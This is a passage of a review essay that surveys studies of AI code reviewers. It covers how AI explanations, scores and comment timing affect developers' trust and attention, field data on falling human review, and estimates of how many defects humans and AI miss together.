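Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, tested how much an AI reviewer should explain. In May 2025 they recruited 34 people online, about half of them working developers and a quarter students. Each participant saw nine pull requests from a public collection of Python algorithms. Each pull request changed fewer than 55 lines, and the project had accepted four and rejected five. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each one, and participants then made their own decision and typed a reason.

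For three of the pull requests, participants saw only the AI's verdict. For another three, they also saw a list of review comments, averaging about 320 words, on matters such as naming, error handling and correctness. For the remaining three, they saw the verdict, the comments and about 470 words of inline explanations, which appeared when they moved the mouse over highlighted code. The explanations gave the evidence behind each comment and described how it had affected the verdict.

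| | Verdict only | Verdict and comments | Verdict, comments and inline explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that agreed with the AI | 67% (68 of 102) | 89% (91 of 102) | 77% (79 of 102) |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Average time per pull request | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |
| Typed reasons that mentioned the AI's recommendation | 0 | 9 | 11 |

Full explanations seem to have made people trust the AI more but follow it less. Gao and colleagues suggest that extra detail gives developers more to object to. This fits with their suggestion: every typed reason that questioned the AI's reasoning came from a review with inline explanations.

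But only two of these differences remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants agreed with the AI more often when they saw comments than when they saw a bare verdict, and they trusted it more with full explanations than with a bare verdict. Adding inline explanations to the comments did not significantly change agreement or trust, and the differences in time were not significant either. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the idea that detail encourages scrutiny as a hypothesis for future work.

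A more basic limitation is that GPT-4o's verdict matched the project's real decision on all nine pull requests. If we take that decision as correct, agreeing with the AI was always right, and any extra scrutiny that the inline explanations prompted led people away from the right answer. The experiment can't show whether explanations help reviewers catch an AI's errors, because GPT-4o's verdicts contained none.

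The comments may have produced the rise from 67% to 89% by informing participants, pointing out real problems they could then see for themselves, or by persuading them, making the verdict sound well reasoned. Suppose people working alone would have decided 60% of the cases correctly. To reach 89% through persuasion alone, they would have to accept the AI's verdict without checking it in 73% of cases and use their own judgement in the rest. They would then also accept a *wrong* verdict 84% of the time. If the comments worked by informing them, far fewer people should accept a wrong verdict, because the reasons given for it would be weak.

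The results fit both accounts. The 60% is an assumption, because nobody in the experiment reviewed the code without an AI verdict. Participants who saw a bare verdict might have agreed with it 67% of the time even if they had ignored it.

The randomisation was also flawed. The software shuffled the pull requests using a programming shortcut that makes some orders more likely than others, so some pull requests appeared too rarely with a particular type of explanation. Everyone still saw one easy, one medium and one hard pull request in each condition. But differences between individual pull requests may explain part of the results, and the gap between comments alone and full explanations is only 12 decisions.

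Gao and colleagues began requiring participants to type reasons for their decisions after some people in a pilot study rushed through the tasks. This requirement may have made participants rely on the AI less, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because it applied to everyone. For a follow-up, the researchers propose pairing each of the three levels of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations, to test whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

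### Scores and risk estimates

Labelling something as written by a person or an AI has had no clear effect on reviewers' decisions, for example among the engineers in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026). A label with a verdict on the code may have more influence.

*The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a double-blind experiment with software engineering students in Germany. The analysis covers 43 students, who each worked through three short pieces of Java code. Next to the code was an "understandability" score that the researchers had made up, on a scale from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). For the same code, one group always saw a 4 and the other always saw an 8. The students worked out what the code would return for various inputs and then rated how hard it was to understand.

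Students who saw scores of 4 gave the three pieces of code a total of 15.4 out of 30, while those who saw 8s gave them 20.8. That is a difference of 1.8 points per piece of code, a little under half the 4-point difference between the displayed scores. Years of Java experience made no clear difference to how closely students followed the score.

The score had no measurable effect on how well the students understood the code. A measure combining speed and correctness averaged 0.37 in both groups, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

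The students had some reason to believe the score, because the instructor had introduced it with an easy example marked 1 and a hard one marked 9. No group worked without a score, so we can't tell whether the 4 lowered ratings, the 8 raised them, or both.

A severity label on an AI comment might have a similar effect. If the AI marked its false warning about line 6 of the library program "High", a reviewer who believed the warning might consider the supposed crash more urgent without understanding the code any better.

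A cue can also help reviewers find defects. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues tested Gherald, a tool that estimates the risk of a change from the project's history. It shows how much experience the change's author has with the project and how often the affected files have had bugs. Gherald does not use a language model, and it doesn't point to any particular defect, so the reviewer still has to search the code.

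The participants reviewed three small changes to a Java library. Those who saw Gherald's risk estimates found 30% of the known defects on average, compared with 12% for those who didn't. Of the 26 people with Gherald, 13 found at least one defect, compared with 5 of the 22 without it. The group with Gherald also did better at ranking the changes by risk.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Yu and colleagues calculated that they needed 106 participants. Ninety people finished, but they excluded 42 of them for reasons such as taking unusually long or saying they hadn't fully understood the changes, which left 48. The result for defects found has a p-value of 0.03, but this comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect only an improvement. A test that could also detect harm would give about 0.06.

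People with Gherald ranked the changes more accurately, so its risk estimates must have been broadly right for these changes. A reviewer who sees a low estimate on a change with a serious bug might search less carefully, but the experiment was not designed to test this. Still, Gherald shows one way to direct attention without offering a ready-made answer, because a reviewer who learns only that a file is risky has no flagged line to check and must read the file.

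No published experiment seems to have tested confidence scores or severity labels on AI review comments, even though Copilot already labels its comments by severity. The two are easy to confuse. Severity is how much harm a problem would do if it were real, and confidence is how likely the comment is to be right. A false warning about a crash can be labelled High because a crash would be serious, and a hurried reviewer may take that label to mean the warning is probably right.

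Accurate confidence scores could help reviewers decide which comments to check. If the damage from a wrong fix takes an hour to repair, a fix with a 60% chance of being right is worth up to 24 minutes of checking, while one with a 95% chance is worth up to 3. If the scores were misleading, reviewers who relied on them would skip the checks they most needed to make. An experimenter could test whether the scores help by showing the same comments with accurate scores, misleading scores and no scores, then counting the correct and wrong comments that people accept.

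### The form of a comment

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied which AI comments developers act on. They collected 22,326 comments from AI reviewers that run as GitHub Actions, which are automated steps that a project can attach to its pull requests. To analyze what makes a comment effective, they excluded some comments, such as those not in English or without a specific suggestion. That left 2,990 AI comments from four tools, all running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 models, and 889 comments by people.

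Developers acted on 9.2% of these AI comments. The rate varied considerably:

| Comparison | Share of AI comments acted on |
|---|---|
| More than half of the comment is code, or it contains no code | 23.2% or 4.2% |
| A person triggered the review, or it ran automatically | 14.4% or 9.0% |
| The author had made at most 124 earlier commits, or more than 1,013 | 16.1% or 3.3% |
| The tool used a GPT-4 model, or a GPT-3.5 model | 12.6% or 5.4% |

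Sun and colleagues conclude that AI comments work better when they are concise, contain code and come from a manually triggered review. The link with code has the strongest support. People also got responses to more of their comments when those comments were code-heavy (90%) than when they contained no code (71%).

The evidence for keeping comments short is weak. In the combined data for people and AI, the correlation is −0.24, weaker than the 0.3 that the researchers treat as meaningful. For AI comments alone, length is not among the ten most important features. The finding on manual triggering is based on only 104 comments. The overall difference is not statistically significant, although the difference is significant within each of the two tools that people triggered by hand. Developers who ask for a review are probably also more willing to act on it.

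About half of the AI comments that developers acted on came from a single tool, CodeRabbit's ai-pr-reviewer. It attached its comments to specific lines, and its prompt was more than 400 words long and included an instruction to avoid generalities. The most widely used tool had a short, generic prompt and commented on whole files. Because the tools differed in several ways at once, none of this shows that changing the form of a comment would change how developers respond.

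People may also act on a comment that is wrong. Sun and colleagues classed a comment as "valid" if it contained a specific suggestion that a developer could act on, whether or not the suggestion was correct. A code snippet makes a bad fix as easy to apply as a good one. For example, the AI's false warning about line 6 of the library program could be short, specific and mostly code, but accepting its fix would still erase old debts.

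The difference between new and experienced contributors is ambiguous for the same reason. Newcomers may act on more AI comments because their code has more problems, or because they are worse at recognising bad suggestions.

In one exchange that Sun and colleagues present as a success, the AI proposed a test that would require a data set to keep exactly the same first and last timestamps after a program had thinned it out. A senior developer rejected the idea twice, explaining the second time that rounding would make the test fail. The AI then suggested a version that allowed for small differences, and the developer adopted it. If the developer had accepted the first suggestion, it would also have counted as a comment acted on, but the project would have gained a faulty test.

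### AI first or AI on request

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* describes a study at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which ten developers each reviewed two pull requests from the company's own code, using an AI assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini. For one pull request, the assistant began with a summary and a list of possible problems. For the other, it responded only when the developer asked a question. The researchers built the on-request version partly because of Tufano and colleagues' findings, hoping that reviewers would examine all of the code if they didn't see the AI's hints first.

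Of the ten developers, six preferred to have the AI review first, two preferred to have it on request and two had no clear preference. Those who liked the AI-first version said it helped them find their way around a large or unfamiliar change. This help may have mattered more than usual, because six of the developers were not on the team whose code they were reviewing. Developers tended to favour the on-request version for code they knew well and for risky changes, where they wanted more control.

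Several participants worried about relying too much on the AI, especially when it gave them a summary first. One said, "I feel like maybe I could miss something else." The on-request version had problems too. Some developers used it to ask for the same kind of summary, and one wondered whether they were asking the wrong questions. Answers could also take several minutes, which must have been more irritating for people who had to stop and ask.

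The researchers did not count the defects the developers found, so the experiment can't show which version led to better reviews. They had also built the assistant and were present during the sessions, which may have made the developers more polite about it.

Developers using the on-request version could question the assistant from the start, so it did not test human-first review either. Some participants proposed a human-first arrangement themselves. One suggested starting with an AI summary, looking for problems alone and then asking the AI whether there were any others.

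That suggestion separates the summary from the list of problems, which the AI-first version combined. Some developers found the summary more useful than the list. A team could show the summary at the start and hold back the list, so that reviewers get help with an unfamiliar change without seeing any flagged lines. The summary could still mislead them by leaving out an important part of the change, and nobody seems to have tested this arrangement in code review.

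### Reviewing the code before seeing the AI's comments

Crupi and colleagues advise people to finish their own review before the AI's arrives. Most of the WirelessCar developers would probably dislike that advice. But an AI review may feel most helpful when it saves the reviewer from searching, which is also when it is most likely to narrow the search.

Reviewing first protects the reviewer's independent search, because AI comments that arrive afterwards can't reduce what that person has already found.

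The additional time may be modest for small programs. If the developers who worked without AI in Tufano and colleagues' experiment had then spent a minute and a half checking each of nine AI comments, they would have taken about 55 minutes in total on average, about as long as those who started from the GPT-4 draft. The additional time would be greater for a large, unfamiliar change, because reviewers would have to find their way around the code without the AI's help.

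Software teams already use the same principle in planning poker, where everyone estimates how long a task will take before anyone reveals a number, so nobody starts from a colleague's estimate. Wyrich and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who modified an existing database query finished faster than those who wrote one from scratch, but were less accurate and more overconfident.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of timing more directly, in medical imaging. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with the help of an AI. Some saw its findings from the start, and others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were more sceptical but showed no sign of being better at recognising its mistakes. They were no slower, but they found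 the AI less useful and were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's output may do less harm in code review than in other tasks. A reviewer who has listed three bugs can add a fourth from the AI without taking anything back. But reviewers who have decided that the code is fine are more likely to reject a valid comment, because accepting it means admitting a mistake.

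People may also resent having to think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to slow people down when an AI advised them on replacing ingredients in meals. Depending on the design, participants had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Overall, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

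A team that wants people to review the code before reading the AI comments should therefore expect some complaints and some cheating. Copilot is so fast that a reviewer would usually have to look away on purpose to avoid its comments. Hiding the comments until the reviewer has submitted a draft would make the rule easier to follow. Collapsing them, as Meta did with its AI fixes, would be a milder version.

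Another option is for the author to run the AI reviewer and deal with its comments before asking a colleague to review the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* recommends requiring this step. A developer in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* similarly described the assistant as more of a "pre-review help".

If the AI's comments no longer appear on the page, they can't anchor the colleague. But the colleague may still know that an AI has checked the code, which is enough to cause automation bias. In the interviews for the *Level Up!* study, developers who could trust AI review to clear up many of the defects said they reviewed at a high level with less concern. This saves time if the AI has caught the detailed mistakes. In the library program, the AI missed the mistake at line 22, and a colleague who looked only at the overall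 design would probably miss it too.

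## Human reviewing in projects that have adopted AI reviewers

Most experiments on code review last an hour or so, and the participants don't have to deal with any problems that the code they approve causes later. Records from real projects cover months of ordinary work. Researchers can use them to count the comments people write and the changes each reviewer handles, and to measure how long changes wait before merging.

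Field data can't include defects that nobody found. If a reviewer quickly approves a faulty change without commenting, the record looks just like that of a sound change. Some defects surface later, when developers undo a change (a revert) or submit a bug fix, but others stay hidden for years. Field data therefore can't measure neglect as defined earlier, because that requires knowing which unflagged defects reviewers missed.

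### Two reasons for fewer human comments

The number of comments people write is the best available sign of how much they still contribute. But a fall in that number is ambiguous, as the library program shows if we leave out the AI's false warning:

| What happens | Comments by the colleague | Bug at line 22 |
|---|---|---|
| There is no AI reviewer, and the colleague reports both bugs | 2 | Found |
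| The AI reports line 9, and the colleague searches all the code and reports line 22 | 1 | Found |
| The AI reports line 9, and the colleague replies "good catch" and stops there | 1 | Missed |

After a project adopts an AI reviewer, a human reviewer may write half as many comments as before, either because the AI made the same points first or because the human neglected the rest of the code. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to look at what the comments are about and estimate how many of the AI's points people would have raised themselves.

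### Atlassian's Rovo Dev reviewer

Atlassian, which makes Jira and Bitbucket, tested its AI reviewer, Rovo Dev, on its own engineers' pull requests. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*. They all work for Atlassian, which sells the tool, and the lead author also works at Monash University.

Rovo Dev used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to write comments. Two other models then filtered out comments that seemed false or unlikely to lead to a change in the code. It posted an average of 2.1 comments per pull request. The main comparison covers January to July 2025:

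| | With Rovo Dev comments | Without Rovo Dev comments |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 43,633 | 42,981 |
| Human comments per pull request | 2.87 | 4.45 |
| Median hours from opening to merging | 14.4 | 20.7 |

Pull requests with AI comments had 36% fewer human comments and a 31% shorter median cycle time than those without. However, AI comments were not assigned at random. All the pull requests came from repositories where the tool was available, so those without AI comments were presumably ones where it had nothing to post or did not run, and they may have been a different kind of change. This could bias the comparison in either direction. An AI posts more comments on a large, messy change, which would also attract more human comments, but it may post few on an unusual change that people discuss at length.

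The researchers also compared weekly averages for the year before Atlassian introduced the tool widely with those for the 24 weeks after. Human comments and cycle time were both significantly lower afterwards. This comparison doesn't depend on which pull requests received AI comments, but it had no control group of teams without the tool, so anything else that changed at Atlassian around the same time could have contributed.

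Another test in the same paper helps to show whether the AI was only making comments that human reviewers would otherwise have made. The researchers ran Rovo Dev on 2,068 past code changes and compared its comments with those that people had written. Two comments matched if they were within ten lines of each other and another AI model judged their meaning to be similar. Only 4% of Rovo Dev's comments matched a human one. The paper reports that 40% did not match, so the remaining 56% may be comments that the filters removed. If so, about 9% of the comments that Rovo Dev would have posted matched a human one.

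At 2.1 AI comments per pull request, a match rate of 4% to 9% means that about 0.1 to 0.2 AI comments per pull request duplicated what a person would have said. The difference in human comments was 1.6 per pull request, so by this estimate duplication explains only about a tenth of it, or less. The highest figure from Crupi and colleagues' comparison of human and AI comments was 23%. Even if the AI comments had covered that share of what people would have said, we would expect 3.4 human comments per pull request rather than 2.9.

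The rest of the difference may have explanations other than neglect. Many review comments are questions, answers and thanks, so settling one issue early can make several comments unnecessary. Authors may have fixed problems the AI raised before a colleague looked, and rewritten nearby code that the colleague would have criticised. The match test was also strict and could miss a concern that two people raised at different places in a file.

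Still, the estimate makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that Atlassian's engineers raised fewer points of their own. A company could test this by generating AI comments for every pull request but hiding them in a random half. If people comment less on lines the AI didn't flag when its comments are visible than when they are hidden, the drop can't be explained by the AI having made the same points first.

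On its company blog, Atlassian presents the fall in human comments as reduced workload that frees engineers for more complex tasks. The paper doesn't measure how engineers used any time they saved, or how many defects reached users. Shorter cycle times don't confirm Atlassian's explanation either, because a review can be faster when the AI has resolved the easy problems or when people look less closely.

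Other companies may not see the same speed-up. *Automated Code Review In Practice*, a 2024 industrial study, found that pull requests took longer to close with an AI reviewer. Most of the practitioners surveyed noticed only a minor improvement in code quality.

### GitHub Copilot in open-source projects

Research on Copilot's reviewer found more comments rather than fewer, which at first seems the opposite of Atlassian's result. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026), a Tilburg University study, examined maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects and decide what to merge. It covers 3,937 projects, written mainly in Python, from March 2024 to February 2026. During that time, 689 maintainers started having Copilot review some of their pull requests, and 1,902 did not.

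The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an outcome for maintainers after they adopted Copilot with the change over the same months for maintainers who had not adopted it. Subtracting one change from the other removes lasting differences between the groups and trends that affect everyone, but it works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Copilot.

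After adoption, maintainers had about 14% more review comments per pull request and reviewed about 10% more pull requests. The comment count could easily include Copilot's own comments, because the paper defines it as the number of review comments per pull request that the maintainer checked and doesn't specify whether Copilot's are excluded. The increase in comments therefore may not mean that Copilot gave people more to discuss.

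The increase is small enough that the AI's comments could account for all of it. The researchers added one to each count before taking logarithms, so the 14% applies to the number of comments plus one. For a maintainer whose pull requests get 1.2 comments each, a typical value in the data, that is about 0.3 more comments per pull request. If Copilot reviewed one pull request in five and left two comments each time, it would add an average of 0.4. Human comments could then have fallen slightly while the total rose.

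*Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel and colleagues, 2022) studied an earlier kind of automation on GitHub, review bots that follow fixed rules, for example to check a program's style or scan it for known security problems. As Xu and colleagues summarise the results, projects merged more pull requests after adopting such a bot, but maintainers and contributors communicated less. Much of the lost communication may have been reminders that a bot can give just as well. An AI reviewer also comments on the code's logic, so it can replace, or seem to replace, more of what people used to say.

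#### Why maintainers adopt Copilot

Maintainers choose whether and when to use Copilot. The design accounts for the possibility that adopters were always busier than others, but not for the possibility that they adopted Copilot *because* they were getting busier. A maintainer who expects many more pull requests next month has a good reason to start using an AI reviewer this month. The number of pull requests would then rise after adoption even if Copilot had no effect.

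Pull requests from people jumped in the first month after a maintainer adopted an AI reviewer, then fell back and later dropped below the level for other maintainers. The researchers think contributors were enthusiastic about the new tool, but adopting it during a busy period would produce much the same pattern. Pull requests from bot accounts, which mostly make routine changes automatically, rose steadily.

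Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis without each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed pull request, and again without maintainers' work in projects they own. The results were similar, but neither check rules out that a growing workload led people to adopt Copilot.

#### Merge speed for people and bots

Xu and colleagues also estimated how quickly pull requests merged. At any given moment, an open pull request written by a person was 4.2% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it. Open pull requests written by bots were 21.5% less likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed them.

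The researchers compared both groups with all pull requests that Copilot had not reviewed, whether bots or people wrote them. Bots' pull requests may merge more slowly than people's with or without Copilot, so this comparison does not show that Copilot slows down their review. Measuring its effect would require comparing bots' pull requests with and without Copilot's review.

The result for people depends on the statistical model. Another model accounts for the size of the change and combines people with bots. In that model, a Copilot-reviewed pull request of average size merged at a 15.7% higher rate, and the advantage was smaller for larger changes. Neither model compares the same maintainers before and after adoption, so the faster merging may partly reflect which pull requests people chose to send to Copilot.

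### More approvals without comments

Comment totals can hide a change in how people review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines review more closely, using a mid-sized software company's internal data on 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

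| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

The researchers excluded bot comments from their counts of human comments. Review bots wrote about half of all comments at the company, so a study that combined the two could report active discussion on pull requests that no person had commented on.

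The fall in human review may partly reflect heavier workloads rather than neglect alone. The company's engineers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes without comment as before, so human comments covered a smaller share of the code.

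The number of pull requests that no person reviewed therefore grew very quickly. If 89% of pull requests still had human review in early 2025, then 11 of every 100 had none. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. This goes further than anything in the experiments, where reviewers may neglect some lines but always open the change.

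It isn't clear how much of this the AI reviewer caused. The share of pull requests written by AI rose to about 90% over the same period, and reviewers would probably have fallen behind even without AI comments. But the AI reviews may have made it easier for people to skip a change or approve it without comment, since the AI had already checked it. To separate these explanations, we would need a similar company where the amount of code grew just as fast but nobody used AI to review it.

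Contrary to the general pattern, the average number of human comments per pull request was clearly higher after June 2025 in the researchers' model of individual developers, although a smaller share of pull requests had a human review with a comment. Long discussions on a few pull requests could explain this, as could people replying to the AI.

#### Reverts stayed level

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, and neither did the rate of fixes after merging. This is the best evidence in these studies that less human review did not let many more serious defects through. A company would probably also notice if its product started breaking much more often.

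But a change is reverted only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. The bug in the library's fine limit might instead lead to complaints from borrowers and, months later, a fix. At the company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones, although developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature.

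The number of faulty changes can also grow while the revert rate stays steady. If output triples and 1% of changes still need reverting, users encounter three times as many faulty changes.

### Falling comments per line of code

Human comments have also become sparser in open-source AI projects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations, including leading AI developers. They counted how many comments people left on specific lines per thousand changed lines in pull requests that a person had reviewed.

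In early 2024, before coding agents were common, people wrote about 4.0 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to about 1.8 (46% of the early 2024 level) for pull requests with no detected AI use and about 1.4 (36%) for those with signs of AI-written code. These figures exclude a few accounts that submit hundreds of pull requests per quarter, usually with much less human review.

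A fall of more than half suggests that people pay less attention, which is how Bodkin and colleagues interpret it. But humans still reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use, roughly the same share as before.

The main alternative explanation is that contributors submitted much more code. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If a team wrote the same number of comments while its code grew by that factor, its comment rate would fall to 35% of the original level (1 ÷ 2.83), which is close to the observed drop. Reviewers may therefore have been writing as many comments as before.

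The calculation is rough, because it applies the growth for a typical regular contributor to projects as a whole. The comment rate has other weaknesses too:

- The line counts include files that a program generated, which nobody would normally read line by line.
- An AI often takes more lines than a person to do the same job, so a thousand lines in 2026 may contain less to comment on than a thousand lines in 2024.
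- The researchers could detect AI use only where it left traces, such as a coding tool's signature. They found it in 17% of pull requests by mid-2026, but the true share must be higher, and some of the "non-AI" code was surely AI-written. This may be one reason why the comment rate fell in both groups.

The analysis also doesn't compare projects that use AI reviewers with projects that don't, so it can't show that AI comments caused the decline.

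The dilution can harm the code even if reviewers work as hard as ever. If the number of defects grows in proportion to the number of lines, and people find as many defects as before, their recall falls to about a third. An AI reviewer may catch many of the defects they miss, but a defect that the AI misses is more likely to get through, whether or not the AI comments have changed how anyone reads.

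It is also uncertain how well comments measure attention, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say. Bodkin and colleagues cite McIntosh and colleagues' (2014) study of three open-source projects, which linked participation in reviews to software quality after release. But Rahman and colleagues found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need a later bug fix.

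### What reviewers say they do

Researchers can use surveys to ask reviewers about reading that leaves no record. The largest recent survey is *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. In July and August 2026, they surveyed developers at a large multinational software company where nearly everyone had seen AI review comments. The results are based on 2,590 responses, from about 9% of the people invited.

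Among respondents, 89% said they check whether AI comments are valid, and 57% use them to understand a change or guide their attention. Only 4% mostly ignored them. When asked about their own use of AI for reviewing, 79% said it helped them understand a change and decide where to look.

These answers suggest that most developers neither accept AI comments blindly nor dismiss them, and make it plausible that the comments shape how people read a change. But the answers can't show how carefully people check or what they do with the rest of the code. A developer can tick "checked whether valid" after running a test for ten minutes or glancing at a comment for five seconds. Developers may also overreport checking, since few would want to tell researchers at a software company that they approve comments without it.

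People are especially bad at reporting their own attention, because they can't report a defect they never noticed. In the experiments on file order and AI labels, most participants didn't notice the influence that the researchers measured. A reviewer whose search has narrowed may sincerely believe and report that the review was thorough.

The survey's answers about quality are hard to interpret. Among developers who answered the question, 78% said AI had improved their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. Developers may mean that the review as a whole is better with AI even though their own part is weaker. That would fit with the views that AI comments help and that they lead human reviewers to search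 less widely.

Developers can report their workload more reliably than what they pay attention to. Those who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up with the number of pull requests than those who didn't. Interviews suggest that the heavy workload came before the AI use. One developer had built a reviewing agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. This is also a reason to doubt that Copilot caused the extra pull requests in Xu and colleagues' study.

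About 71% of the developers also said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. A reviewer who leaves the details to the AI will write fewer comments about them, which may be what the team wants. But if the AI misses a mistake in those details, the project's records will still show only a quick approval with few comments.

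## Does neglect still matter as AI reviewers become more accurate?

If the AI finds almost every defect, a colleague who approves a change without reading it does little harm. AI reviewers have improved much since the GPT-4 review drafts of early 2024. The harm from neglect now depends on how many defects the AI still misses and how many of those a person would catch.

### What the reviewer and the AI find together

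A short formula separates the two contributions:

R = c·k + (1 − c)·u

*R* is the share of all defects that are listed in the final review, and *c* is the share that the AI flags. The human reviewer keeps a share *k* of the correct flags and finds a share *u* of the defects that the AI did not flag. Neglect is the drop in *u* when the reviewer can see AI comments.

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, *c* was 0.42 and *R* was 0.50. If developers kept every correct flag (*k* = 1), the formula gives a *u* of about 0.14, the same as the earlier estimate. If they kept only 89%, as they did for draft issues in general, *u* is about 0.22. Both figures mix a mean with a median, and a low *u* may only mean that the defects the AI missed are harder for people to find too.

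Now suppose the AI flags 80% of the defects and the reviewer keeps all of its correct comments. If the reviewer looks at nothing else, the review catches 80% of the defects, well above the 50% that developers typically found alone. If the reviewer also finds half of the unflagged defects, the review catches 90%. Neglect therefore doubles the number of missed defects, from 10 in every 100 to 20.

| Share the AI flags | Defects that escape, per 100, if the reviewer finds half of the unflagged ones | If the reviewer finds none of them | Cost of neglect |
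|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 29 | 58 | 29 |
| 80% | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The doubling is the same in every row because it depends only on *u*. A better AI reduces the number of defects at stake.

As the AI improves, rejecting its correct comments also does more harm. At *c* = 0.8, if *k* falls from 1 to 0.89, about 9 more defects in every 100 are missed, almost as many as a careful search of the unflagged code would find. A reviewer who reads everything but dismisses AI comments too readily may therefore do little better than one who accepts them all and reads nothing else.

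### When people and AI miss the same defects

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) estimates the value of a human-AI pair by multiplying the human's and the AI's failure rates. If a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 60%, together they miss 20% × 40%, or 8%. The multiplication is valid only if they miss hazards independently. If the same hazards are hard for both, the pair misses more.

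The difference matters most when the AI is good. The next table shows a reviewer who finds 50% of all defects alone, paired with an AI that flags 80%. Because the reviewer's total is fixed at 50%, the more they find of the defects the AI flags, the fewer they find of the 20% it misses.

| Share of the flagged defects the reviewer would find alone | Share of the unflagged defects (*u*) | Found together |
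|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 55% | 30% | 86% |
| 60% | 10% | 82% |
| 62.5% | 0% | 80% |

A modest overlap removes most of the gain from independent reading, because flagged defects outnumber unflagged ones four to one. The reviewer in the last row is as skilled as the one in the first, but finds nothing new by reading the rest of the code.

### Where AI reviewers stand now

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* estimates both *c* and *u* for real bugs. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and people reported the other half afterwards. AI agents reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug, and the researchers counted only the agents' five highest-ranked comments.

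In July 2026, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% in February, so the best figure today is probably higher. Claude Opus 5 found more of the bugs that human reviewers had caught (79.6%) than of those they had missed (64.2%), so people and AI tend to miss the same bugs.

Together, the human reviewers and this agent found 82.1% of the bugs. This implies people had caught about 36% of the bugs the agent missed, compared with 55% of those it found. If the human reviewers and the agent had missed bugs independently, the total would have been 86%. If the human reviewers had found nothing the agent missed, 28.1% of the bugs would have escaped instead of 17.9%, an increase of more than half.

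The 36% depends on the benchmark's equal split between bugs caught before and after merging. If reviewers in practice catch only 30% of bugs, the same detection rates imply a *u* of about 20%. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has reported, and *c* and *u* are unknown for those.

Three other recent tests cover different kinds of defects:

- Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, used 265 review tasks built from changes that had introduced security flaws into nine major systems, including Firefox and OpenSSL.
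- Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models judge AI-written fixes for Django, a Python web framework. The wrong fixes had passed the project's usual tests, which made them hard to spot.
- Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested older and smaller models on 174 changes to Python projects, each with a bug that came to light after merging.

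| Test | Weakest result | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, all open-source bugs | 33% | 71.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, security flaws | 32.5% | 78.1% |
| Shen and colleagues, wrong fixes rejected | 22% | 55% |
| Pereira and colleagues, bugs found after merging | 8.1% or lower | 33.7% |

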